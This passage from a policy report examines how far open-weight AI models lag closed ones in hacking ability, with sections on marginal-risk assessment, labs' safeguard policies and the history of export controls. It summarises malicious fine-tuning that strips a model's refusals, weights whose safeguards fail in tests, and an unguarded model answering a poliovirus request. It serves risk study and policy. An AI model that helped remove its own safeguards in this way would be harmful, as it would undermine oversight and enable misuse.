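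Emberson's earlier estimate for Epoch AI, from October 2025, averaged the delay differently. For each level of the index that both kinds of model had reached since 2023, he measured the time between the first model of each kind to reach it. The mean was 3.5 months, which Epoch rounded to three in its headline, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Epoch describes its 2026 estimate of four months as slightly larger. The two estimates are poor evidence that open-weight models are falling further behind, because four months is well within the earlier interval and the averages are of different kinds.

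A lag in months is also a poor measure of how much worse the open-weight model is. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) converts the lag into a difference in capability, using measurements by the research organisation METR of the longest tasks that models complete half the time. Closed models' task length doubles about every 5.5 months, and open-weight models trail by about 4.4 months. The best closed model can therefore handle tasks about 2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5), or 1.74, times as long. Mozilla also finds that open-weight models' task length doubles faster, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in about eleven months. That forecast is weak because it relies on a small difference between two short trends. Mozilla, whose business grew out of open software, also has an interest in open-weight models catching up.

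### Government tests of hacking ability

For assessing misuse risk, measuring the lag in a dangerous skill is more useful than measuring the lag in general ability. AISI's July 2026 study of hacking is the most detailed public attempt to do this. It compared two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models on two kinds of test.

Seventy short tasks covered skills such as finding flaws, attacking websites and figuring out how a program works without its source code. AISI graded each task by how much experience a person would need to complete it.

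| Level | Typical person | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Technical background, little security knowledge | 18 |
| Apprentice | About 1–3 years in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3–10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released in February, which gives a lag of four months. It matched them at all four levels, although eight tasks are few for a comparison at expert level. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI repeated the comparison with its full set of 96 tasks and 20 times the token budget, and found that the same closed models were the closest matches.

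The other test used simulated networks in which a model had to plan and carry out a whole attack by itself. The main one imitates a company network of about 20 machines. A full attack on it takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. GLM-5.2 also kept pace with the newer Opus 4.6 up to step 11, but then stalled.

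The range "four to seven months" combines a result for short tasks with a result for long attacks, so it is not a margin of error around one number. AISI considers the long-attack result weaker evidence because it comes from few simulated networks and doesn't show whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long task. The networks also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, which made them easier to attack than a well-defended company. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

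AISI compares the new figure with a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. This suggests that the gap is narrowing, but the older range comes from internal tests, and the new figure is based on two models. The comparison also came just after Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever recorded, which no open-weight model had yet matched. AISI says its result doesn't predict whether one would.

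CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 in the same month with mostly different tests. One of them, ExploitBench, gives the model 41 real flaws in the software that Chrome uses to run web pages' code, and scores how powerful an attack the model can build from each. GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the available marks, against 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Mythos Preview. CAISI then combined results from several tests using *item response theory*, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. On the resulting scale, 400 more points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten, which would raise an even chance to about 91%.

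By this measure, GLM-5.2's hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, which is just over four months older. Two government teams using largely separate tests therefore matched it to the same closed model, which supports the four-month figure better than either result alone. But in CAISI's assessment, GLM-5.2's general ability was closest to that of GPT-5.2, released six months before it, so the open-weight model was further behind in general ability than in hacking.

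Epoch's figures suggest that open-weight models lag further behind on hacking than on general ability, the opposite of CAISI's result. Barry put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on hacking in October 2026, compared with Epoch's four months for general ability in May. The models, dates and indexes all differ, so these figures don't directly contradict CAISI, but it isn't safe to assume that hacking always spreads faster than other skills, or always slower.

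### Why the estimates disagree

The table sets the main estimates side by side.

| Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General index, average since 2023 | 3.5 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index, daily average for January–May | 4 months, or 6 under the strict rule |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, general ability | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | 4 months |
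| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, long simulated attacks | Nearly 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task completed | 4.4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking index | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general index | 2 months at release, 3 on 3 December |

**Benchmark leakage.** A model can do well on a public test because its developer trained it on the questions or many similar ones. Zhipu described GLM-5.2's coding ability as between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which would put it at most two months behind. But CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own unpublished software test. GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81% on a well-known public test of software repairs, compared with 42% and 78% on the unpublished test. Leakage may not fully explain why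 the gap is wider on the unpublished test, because the tests differ in other ways too and the best models are running out of room to improve on the public one.

The pattern extends beyond one model. Across 17 benchmarks in the first half of 2026, open-weight models were roughly 8 to 10 months behind on tests with private questions and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Epoch thinks its own four-month estimate is too short for the same reason. Some of the private tests may overstate the delay, though, because companies that host open-weight models for testers sometimes run them badly. CAISI guarded against this by running GLM-5.2 itself and checking that it could reproduce two of Zhipu's published scores.

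**Unreleased models.** Most estimates measure the lag from the date the public can use a closed model, but a laboratory may have had the ability for months by then. Both Epoch and Raschka give this as a reason the true lag may be longer. The right starting date depends on the purpose. Defenders who received Mythos Preview in April could begin work then, whatever happened to the public version, while everyone else had to wait until they learned what was coming.

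Testers *elicit* a capability by giving a model good instructions, tools and enough time. They exaggerate the lag if they do this better for closed models than for open ones, and they can find no lag if they leave a closed model's safeguards on. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports Zhipu's own result for GLM-5.3 on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws. The model scored 84.5%, ahead of the newest closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI. That would mean there is no lag, but a rival that tests those closed models through their public services probably runs into their filters against hacking. CAISI avoided this problem in its capability tests by using versions of the US models without those filters.

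**Choice of test.** Every benchmark eventually becomes too easy, so researchers have to change tests as models improve, and the same model may rank differently on old and new tests. Epoch rated Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, level with the best closed model at the time. Raschka puts it 71 days behind. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up?*, which scores models separately on the benchmarks of each era, treats the same release as the point when open models caught up with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older OpenAI model. In Interconnects' *What comes next with open models*, Nathan Lambert judges that open models have always been 6 to 18 months behind in overall usefulness, which no index fully captures.

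An average lag is measured at capability levels that closed models passed some time ago, so it can't show whether open-weight developers can match a sudden jump at the frontier. AISI raised this concern in July about the spring's jump, made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. But Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out only about five months after Claude Mythos 5, the closed model it matched on AISI's newer networks, and AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held.

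The easiest bias to miss comes from leaving out capability levels that open-weight models haven't yet matched, which makes the average delay look too short. Suppose closed models reach level A in January, level B in March and level C in June. Open-weight models match A in April and B in July, but still haven't matched C by December. The average delay for A and B is 3.5 months. Including C at the six months elapsed so far raises the average to 4.3 months, and even that is too low because C is still unmatched.

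Epoch's October 2025 average covers only capability levels that both open-weight and closed models had reached. Leaving out the levels that open-weight models have not yet matched makes diffusion look faster than it is, just as a survival study would make a disease look deadlier if it left out patients who were still alive when the study ended. The omission matters most for the hardest capabilities, which are often the ones a government is trying to keep scarce.

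Leakage, unreleased models and unmatched capability levels suggest that the usual figures are too short, while weak elicitation of open-weight models suggests that they are too long. For hacking in 2026, a delay of four to seven months is a reasonable working range, and the upper half fits long, independent attacks better. Using that range for biology would be a guess, and AISI warns against applying its figures to other fields.

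### What a lag shows about the prevention window

A lag estimates how long a prevention window may last, but it cannot show that the window has closed. That requires evidence about a particular capability and a particular group of attackers, because a model can match the frontier on average while lacking the skill that matters. The clearest case is Kimi K3, the leading open-weight model. On 1 August 2026, someone relying on a general index would have concluded that open-weight models had caught up with that spring's closed models, yet Kimi K3 failed every time to take control of a target program in NIST's test.

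The window may also stay open for some people after an open-weight model truly matches a closed one, because they may lack the chips to run a large model, the money for repeated attempts or the skill to set it up. In the calculation above, the stopping share starts to fall when an equivalent open-weight model arrives, but the lag can't be used to predict how steeply it will fall. The window can also close before then. The young man in Addis Ababa didn't need an open-weight model, because two closed ones did what he asked.

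For planning, the spread of lags matters as much as the average. Raschka gives the lag at release for five prominent open-weight models.

| Model | Lag at release |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 days |
| Kimi K3 | 95 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 days |

Amazon's figure is of little use for judging misuse, because a better open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was already available when Ergo came out. The other four figures average 90 days. Defenders who had allowed 90 days each time would have finished too late twice. A ministry that needs to be ready before attackers should therefore plan for a lag near the short end of the range. If it is instead deciding whether a restriction has become useless, it should wait for a direct test of the capability in question.

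Forecasts of when the lag will vanish deserve less trust than measurements of it. Dborin, in *Prediction*, used a chart of this kind to forecast that a frontier open model would arrive on 3 December 2026. On that day, Raschka found the best open model 93 days behind the frontier.

### What could lengthen the lag

Every estimate so far assumes that companies will keep releasing the weights of their strong models, but they may stop. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published in October 2026 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, examines this possibility. Meta's Llama models were once the best that anyone could download, but Epoch lists Muse Spark, which Meta released in April 2026, as available only through Meta's service. Epoch also lists Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through Alibaba's service, although earlier Qwen models were open.

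Other companies have moved in the opposite direction. Mozilla reported in September that a major US laboratory had returned to open weights, and that Washington had debated banning them and decided against it. Amazon published Ergo's weights on 1 December. The risk of misuse depends less on how many companies publish weights than on whether any company near the frontier still does. If Moonshot had not published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, the best open-weight model on 3 December would have been Ergo or something better, and the lag on Raschka's index would have been at most 177 days instead of 93. Moonshot's decision therefore shortened the lag by up to twelve weeks. This also limits what a national ban could achieve, since an American ban would have stopped Ergo's release but left the lag at 93 days.

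Open-weight developers can also add their own delay. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a service in October and published the weights in November, and Zhipu at first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners. Such pauses last weeks, which is a meaningful share of a lag measured in months.

In the long run, money may affect the lag between closed and open models more than policy does. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert suggests that closed laboratories could pull ahead by training their models directly on feedback from their many users. Companies that give their models away don't get this feedback in the same way. He thinks the long-term course of open models depends more on economics than on ability. If revenue determines who can afford to build the next generation, the lag could lengthen without any government acting. But he also expects companies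 to use open models increasingly for repetitive work, which would give some developers a reason to keep publishing them.

That kind of use doesn't directly help an attacker, but it makes diffusion harder to reverse. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American companies large and small were building on Chinese open-weight models, and warned that removing them later would take years. If a model were restricted, a firm that had built its customer service or programming tools on it would have to test and pay for a replacement.

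## Judging a new AI model against what is already available

A lag shows roughly when other models catch up, but laboratories and governments have to decide about one model at a time. They usually ask about each model's *marginal risk*, the risk its release would add beyond what existing tools already make possible. Marginal risk can be calculated from the stopping share. If a restriction still prevents a fifth of a $1 billion yearly harm, lifting it has a marginal risk of $200 million a year.

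How much risk a new AI model seems to add depends on which existing tools it is compared with. Suppose criminals would manage 100 successful break-ins a year with the tools of 2021 and 160 with the AI models that anyone can download today, and that a new open-weight model would raise the number to 168. A developer who wants to publish the model will prefer to say that it adds 5% to today's number, but the total would then be 68% higher than with the tools of 2021.

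### Six steps, applied to finding software flaws

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps, adapted from computer security, for assessing marginal risk. One of its examples is the use of AI to find software flaws automatically.

| Step | Their answer in 2024 |
|---|---|
| 1. Who would do what? | Lone hackers, small groups or states would search for flaws with AI |
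| 2. How large is the risk without open models? | Already substantial. Attackers need only one flaw, and free tools for finding flaws have existed for years |
| 3. What defences exist? | Layers of protection, rewards for people who report flaws, and defenders' own use of the same tools |
| 4. What do open models add? | No known case of an attacker succeeding with one |
| 5. How easily could defenders respond? | Fairly easily, since AI also helps them test code and they have better access to their own systems |
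| 6. What does the answer assume? | Defenders keep the better tools and invest in using them, and better models don't upset the balance |

They concluded that the marginal risk was low. They also doubted that closed models were much safer for this purpose, because a program's owner and an attacker may both look for flaws in it, and a company that monitors its users cannot easily tell the two apart. When they showed a piece of flawed code to ChatGPT and to Meta's open-weight Llama 2, both models spotted the problem.

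The answers to the fourth and sixth steps have since changed. GLM-5.3 can build complete attacks, and anyone can download it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, reports that the company's closed model Astra can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The 2024 verdict was reasonable at the time, but it relied on an assumption about future models that held for about two years. A finding of low marginal risk therefore needs a date, and its assumptions need rechecking when better models appear.

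The same steps gave the opposite result for faked sexual images of real people. Kapoor and colleagues found considerable marginal risk there, because people with little skill could use open models tuned to produce images of a particular person. They acknowledge that their method doesn't weigh a release's risks against its benefits and cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of.

### Which evidence was missing

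Kapoor and colleagues then checked seven earlier studies against the six steps, one study for each kind of misuse linked to open models, and found six incomplete. The studies of phishing, hacking, disinformation and biological weapons offered no evidence on the fourth step, the comparison itself. The phishing study, for example, considered criminals using a language model to write personalised emails, but not whether those emails would get past mail services' existing filters. The disinformation study counted the savings on writing posts but left out the cost of running fake accounts and avoiding moderators, which is probably larger. An incomplete study may still be right about the danger, but it can't show that open models have made anything worse.

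Researchers have since filled some of these gaps. AISI and CAISI compared open-weight and closed models on the same hacking tasks. The files from Addis Ababa showed how much a man of modest skill could do with closed models, which is part of the baseline for judging any open model. Hugging Face's investigation gave an example of an open-weight model helping the defenders.

Most of the new evidence still measures what models can do, and very little measures added harm. A count of break-ins with and without a particular open-weight model would be much better, but attackers seldom reveal their tools. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, so they can't show how much ordinary defences would reduce the extra risk.

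Weaker evidence is also still cited. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes a demonstration by Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, in which an open-weight model without guardrails answered a request for help with making poliovirus. The demonstration shows that the model no longer refused, but the model's marginal risk depends on whether the answer was correct and more useful than what a web search would have found.

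### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to measure the model's marginal risk directly. An attacker who has the weights can retrain the model, so counting how often it refused dangerous requests would not have been enough. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers did the retraining themselves, a method they call *malicious fine-tuning*. They assumed an attacker with expert staff and millions of dollars of computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch.

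They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusals fell to almost zero, and it kept its general abilities. For biology, they then trained it to search the web and gave it specialist questions, including laboratory procedures in which it had to find deliberate errors. For hacking, they used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, security puzzles that are solved by finding a hidden piece of text.

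They compared the result with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) to find out whether gpt-oss would add to what people could already download. They also compared it with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" danger level. In biology, a model reaches that level when it can meaningfully help novices create known threats.

| Test | Retrained gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
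|---|---|---|
| Four biology tests run by OpenAI | One point better on one, worse on three | Best overall, but clearly ahead on only one |
| Four biology tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio | About equal on average | 3–5 points above DeepSeek R1 with web access |
| Hacking puzzles | Worse | Not compared |
| Simulated networks | Neither solved any without hints | Not compared |

Retraining helped in biology mainly because the model stopped refusing and made good use of the web. It barely helped in hacking, where the model managed its time badly, misused its tools and gave up on promising approaches. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably could not.

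OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capability already available but would not significantly advance it, which contributed to the decision to publish. If anything, the comparison with other open-weight models overstated what gpt-oss added, because OpenAI did not retrain those models and so underestimated what an attacker could already get from them. But OpenAI may also have underestimated what gpt-oss itself could do, because it used small training sets and simple tools, and an attacker could try adding back the hazardous biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out. The finding that gpt-oss scored below o3 also offered limited reassurance about biology, because OpenAI had treated a newer closed model, ChatGPT Agent, as having reached the High level the month before.

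### What laboratories may do when a rival goes first

A laboratory can use the same reasoning to relax the safeguards on its closed models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers the case in which another developer builds or releases a system with High or "Critical" capability (the most dangerous level) and lacks comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then adjust the safeguards it requires in that area, on these conditions:

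- It has rigorously confirmed that the other developer has done this.
- It judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to prove it.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause could lead to such a release, though only with some safeguards in place. It is unclear how strong those safeguards would have to be. If the rival has published weights whose safeguards fail most of the time, as GLM-5.3's did in Anthropic's tests, almost any protection is stronger. OpenAI also takes rivals into account less visibly, by including the baseline risk from other companies' models in its ordinary review of whether safeguards are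 sufficient. The four conditions do not apply to that review.

OpenAI does not appear to have used the clause. In its main decision about a dangerous model in 2026, it instead paused work on Astra in August because the model might have reached the Critical level for hacking, then required stronger safeguards once further tests confirmed that it had. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing required. OpenAI also announced that it was rewriting the framework, so the clause may change.

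Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company, whatever its rivals did, not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk "below acceptable levels". Anthropic dropped that unconditional commitment in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company wrote in July that this situation had not yet arisen.

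The current policy allows Anthropic to argue that its models add relatively little to the risk that other AI systems unavoidably pose. If Anthropic considers the industry-wide risk high and relies partly on this argument to go ahead, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. It must also admit when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model's marginal contribution is small.

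According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, must also approve a decision based partly on marginal risk. The policy's July text requires their approval only if marginal risk plays a "major role". Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic doesn't promise in these cases to stay more protective than the rival developer. The policy sets thresholds for four dangers, and hacking isn't one of them, so these rules might not cover a decision about a model like Mythos Preview.

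In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind warned that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones, but it set no conditions like OpenAI's. The warning doesn't oblige the company to announce that it has relaxed its protocols, so outsiders would struggle to tell whether it had. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced a third version of the framework that September, covering a wider range of risks.

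Under Meta's February 2025 framework, a model reached the most serious level of danger only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome, so the definition required a comparison with what was already available. A rival's release could move a Meta model out of that level without Meta changing any rule or making an exception. OpenAI credits Meta's framework as one influence on its own criteria, which include a requirement that the danger be "net new".

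### What the US government reviews

The US government once had a plan for making such judgments itself. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required the Commerce Department to report on the risks and benefits of open weights, and the department's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, did so in July 2024. The NTIA found too little evidence to justify restrictions at the time. It proposed that the government collect evidence, evaluate it against set thresholds and, if the results warranted it, take action such as restricting access to some weights.

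President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and his administration's AI Action Plan that July encouraged open-weight models. CAISI now does some of the collecting and evaluating, but the NTIA's scheme never got thresholds at which a test result would trigger a restriction. CAISI also published its assessment of GLM-5.2 when anyone could already download the model, so the assessment could inform defenders but not prevent the release.

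In 2026 the White House started a voluntary safety review of new models. Little about it is public, but according to MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, it apparently excludes open-weight models. He attributes this partly to a campaign by the chipmaker Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association against a ban on Chinese open models. MacCarthy also opposes a ban, but he objects to exempting open models from review. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 had got into an outside company's systems during a security test, and in August Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2. MacCarthy sees no reason why publishing the weights should excuse Meta from testing the new version as rigorously as the old one.

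Anyone can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, which is a good reason not to rely on them, but reviewers could test the model without them, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. That would address the usual objection that reviewing the safeguards is pointless. MacCarthy also wants the government to ban open-weight models that fail, and expects hosting sites and cloud companies to enforce the ban. The ban might deter casual users but would do much less to stop people who already have a copy or live abroad, which is why he also calls for cooperation with China.

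Leaving out open-weight models weakens the review of closed ones too. A closed model's marginal risk depends on what people can already download, so reviewers who don't test open-weight models have to rely on someone else's estimate of the baseline.

### Small steps and shared excuses

Suppose ten open-weight models come out in turn, each adding 5% to the risk that existed just before it. Every developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk, but the total has risen by 1.05¹⁰ − 1, or 63%. Fifteen such releases would more than double it. Risk compounds this way only if each model is somewhat more useful to attackers than the last, since ten equivalent models would add very little after the first. Wallace and colleagues recognised this problem in their own method, warning that a series of open-weight releases could reach a dangerous level without any clear jump. They advised developers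 to consider absolute risk as well.

Two developers can also each point to the other's model as an excuse for releasing their own, which Shevlane and Dafoe warned about. Suppose each has a model that would let criminals carry out 50 more break-ins a year, and having both models would be no more useful to them than having one. Withholding only one model would prevent no break-ins, while withholding both would prevent all 50.

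OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival partly solves the problem. If every developer made the same promise, the least protective one could never use the clause, and companies could not keep taking turns to lower their standards. But a single developer that makes no such promise can lower the standard the others have to beat.

Financial interests complicate these judgments further. People who want to publish a model gain if others believe that the prevention window has closed, while companies that sell access to closed models gain if others believe it is open. Several of the people who wrote the six-step framework worked at Hugging Face, Meta, GitHub or Mozilla, all of which distribute or support open models or software. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that "we are in a defender's window", a brief period in which AI may favour defenders, and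 asks governments to set security requirements for developers and the companies that host models. Such rules might burden small hosts of open-weight models more than OpenAI, although OpenAI also publishes some open weights.

A claim can be true even when the company making it benefits from it. Defenders did have about five months between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3, for example. But such a claim deserves more weight when outsiders can repeat the test behind it, as they can with a published model, than when it depends on the company's private judgment.

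### Fixed baselines, absolute limits and outside evaluators

A fixed baseline keeps the combined effect of small increases from being overlooked. In the example of ten releases, a rule that the total may not rise more than 25% above its original level would stop the fifth. Both companies already use fixed dates to help decide whether a model counts as dangerous. OpenAI asks whether a model gives novices meaningful help with biological weapons compared with the tools of 2021. Anthropic suggests a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as the comparison for its threshold on new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The clauses about rivals contain no such date, so the baseline can still gradually rise when a company decides how much protection a model needs.

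Comparing a new model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools of 2021, can't show whether withholding it would still do any good. The model may look very dangerous beside those tools, but if it is no better than models that are already widely available, withholding it would prevent almost nothing. Decision-makers therefore need to compare it with the fixed baseline to judge the total risk, and with the models already available to judge how much it adds. When the total risk is high and the new model's contribution is close to zero, spending on adaptation will usually do more good than spending on keeping that model private.

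An absolute limit forbids releases above a certain level of risk, whatever rivals do. Anthropic's earlier promise was such a limit, and the company's reason for dropping it is a serious objection to any limit that one company adopts alone. A limit that bound all developers would avoid this objection. Anthropic recommends that third parties judge every frontier developer's case for safety and that countries harmonise their standards of evidence, but no company can achieve this alone.

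Outside evaluators can reduce the conflict of interest if they don't depend on the developer. Anthropic's rules bar a reviewing organisation from having a financial interest in the company, and its trust must approve the reviewer. But a full outside review is compulsory only when a report both covers a model that can automate AI research and leaves out important information. Relying on marginal risk does not make a review compulsory, although the trust can request one. OpenAI promises independent testing only if testers are available and it decides that a release warrants testing. For an open-weight model, evaluators need access before publication, while their findings can still change the decision.

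## How export-control law tests whether a restriction still works

Laboratories decide for themselves whether a rival's product has made their restrictions pointless, but American export law has a formal procedure for settling such claims. The Export Administration Act of 1979 let a company ask the Commerce Department to lift a national security control on the ground that foreign buyers could get an equivalent product elsewhere, a condition called *foreign availability*. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the procedure, whose rules were still in force in May 2026.

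### The four criteria

BIS's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria* sets four conditions, and a competing product must meet all of them:

- **Available in fact.** The country in question makes the product or can get it from a third country.
- **Foreign source.** The supplier is outside US jurisdiction.
- **Sufficient quantity.** There is enough of it to make the control ineffective. For countries such as China and Russia, this means enough to meet their military needs, so that American exports would add nothing significant.
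- **Comparable quality.** It is alike in function, technological approach, performance, service life and anything else relevant to the purpose of the control.

If a foreign firm could make 20 suitable machines a year and an army needed 500, the control would still be effective, however good the 20 were.

Anyone may submit a claim, though a company that has just been refused an export licence has 90 days to submit one. A technical advisory committee can also certify availability, and the commerce secretary can start an assessment on his or her own initiative. Useful evidence includes sales receipts, shipping papers, catalogues, eyewitness reports and laboratory comparisons, and BIS usually wants several kinds for each criterion. It also collects information from the intelligence agencies and the Departments of Defense and State. The secretary has four months to decide an outside claim and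 90 days to decide a committee's.

If the secretary finds foreign availability, BIS removes the licence requirement for the product and for less capable versions of it. The president can override the finding on national security grounds, but only for six months, during which the government must negotiate with the supplying countries to end the foreign availability. The president can extend this period by up to twelve months by certifying to Congress that the talks are progressing. If the talks fail, BIS must lift the control. The procedure covers only national security controls, so the government can still restrict a product for foreign policy reasons. It also does not apply to encryption products that were once on the munitions list.

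The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 replaced most of the 1979 act. It still requires a process for assessing whether comparable foreign products make a control ineffective, but it doesn't specify the remedy. The deadlines and the time-limited override remain in the BIS rules, which still cite the old act. When officials choose which "emerging and foundational technologies" to control, the 2018 act also requires them to consider how far foreign countries have developed the technology, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and how well controls would limit its spread. None of their findings on these points would require the government to lift a control. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) applies these considerations to AI. It also finds that courts generally defer to the agencies on exports, so a company that disagrees has little recourse.

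### Two bounds for powerful computers

The most instructive use of this reasoning came largely outside the formal procedure. During the Cold War, the United States restricted exports of powerful computers because they helped with nuclear weapons, codebreaking and anti-submarine warfare. By the 1990s, it defined a "supercomputer" by a threshold in millions of theoretical operations per second (Mtops), and ordinary business computers kept exceeding it. The Commerce and Defense Departments commissioned a study of where to set the threshold.

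*Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995) begins with three premises: some important military tasks need powerful computers, some hostile countries can carry out those tasks, and the computers have features that make control possible. A control has no purpose unless the first two hold, and it cannot work unless the third does.

The *lower bound* is the power of the best machine that a hostile country can get despite controls. This is either the best computer available inside such countries or the best Western computer that nobody can keep track of, whichever is more powerful. Machines are harder to track when they are small, cheap, sold through dealers, common on the second-hand market or easy to upgrade. The Silicon Graphics Challenge had most of these features. Several thousand were in use, and a customer could buy a modest one for a few hundred thousand dollars or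 less and add processors later without the maker's help. Goodman and colleagues assumed that such machines became uncontrollable about two years after they first shipped, which put the lower bound at 4,000–5,000 Mtops in mid-1995.

The *upper bound* is the computing power needed for the least demanding important military task that a machine at the lower bound can't perform. To find it, Goodman and colleagues asked people who did such work what the least powerful computer they could use was. One group of tasks started at about 7,000 Mtops. Another, which included weather forecasts for military operations and defence against anti-ship missiles, started at about 10,000.

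A threshold makes sense only between the two bounds. A threshold of 3,000 Mtops would have burdened exporters without keeping the machines from anyone, while one of 12,000 would have allowed the export of computers that were both controllable and militarily useful. Setting it at 7,000 instead of 4,000 gave up very little protection.

The method also shows when to end controls. They lose their purpose once the lower bound exceeds the computing power needed for every important task, or once it gets so close to the most powerful machines that there is no room for a threshold between them. Goodman and colleagues expected the lower bound to reach about 7,500 Mtops by late 1996 or 1997 and to exceed 16,000 before the end of the decade, so they recommended a review at least once a year. Many tasks already fell below the lower bound. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin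 and Fergusson 2006) gives the example of the F-22 fighter, which its engineers designed on a 958-Mtops machine.

### A thousandfold rise in eight years

The first two thresholds below were general definitions of a supercomputer. From 1996 the government divided countries into four tiers, and the later thresholds applied to civilian buyers in the third tier, which included China, Russia and India.

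| Announced | Licence needed above (Mtops) |
|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

Military buyers in those countries faced a lower limit of 2,000 Mtops in 1996 and 6,500 in 1999, until the government abolished the distinction in August 2000. From early 1994 to early 2002, the threshold doubled about every ten months on average.

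Mass-market chips drove much of this. Designing a fast processor cost so much that only sales of personal computers and workstations could cover it, so makers of large computers began combining dozens of ordinary processors. Other countries could do the same. India, frustrated by the price of foreign supercomputers and the conditions attached to them, introduced its own 64-processor machine in 1992 using chips anyone could buy. By 2002 a single Intel Itanium chip was rated at 6,500 Mtops and a server with 32 of them at about 190,000 Mtops, which was the basis for the last threshold in the table.

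Buyers could get round the threshold by linking separate computers into a cluster. *Export Controls* (2000), by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office), called the system ineffective and reported that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 Mtops from readily available parts. The licence threshold was then 28,000 Mtops, so a buyer could legally assemble two and a half times the computing power that could be exported in a single machine without a licence.

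But that comparison overstates what clusters could do. They work well for tasks that divide into independent pieces, but less well when the processors must constantly exchange data. Officials at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory told GAO that clusters were harder to operate than to build. A Defense Department analysis in October 2001 concluded that a cluster was not equivalent to a single powerful machine, while the State Department maintained that clustering had made control impossible. The departments disagreed about whether clusters were of comparable quality to single machines, which could not be determined by counting theoretical operations.

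### What the auditors found missing

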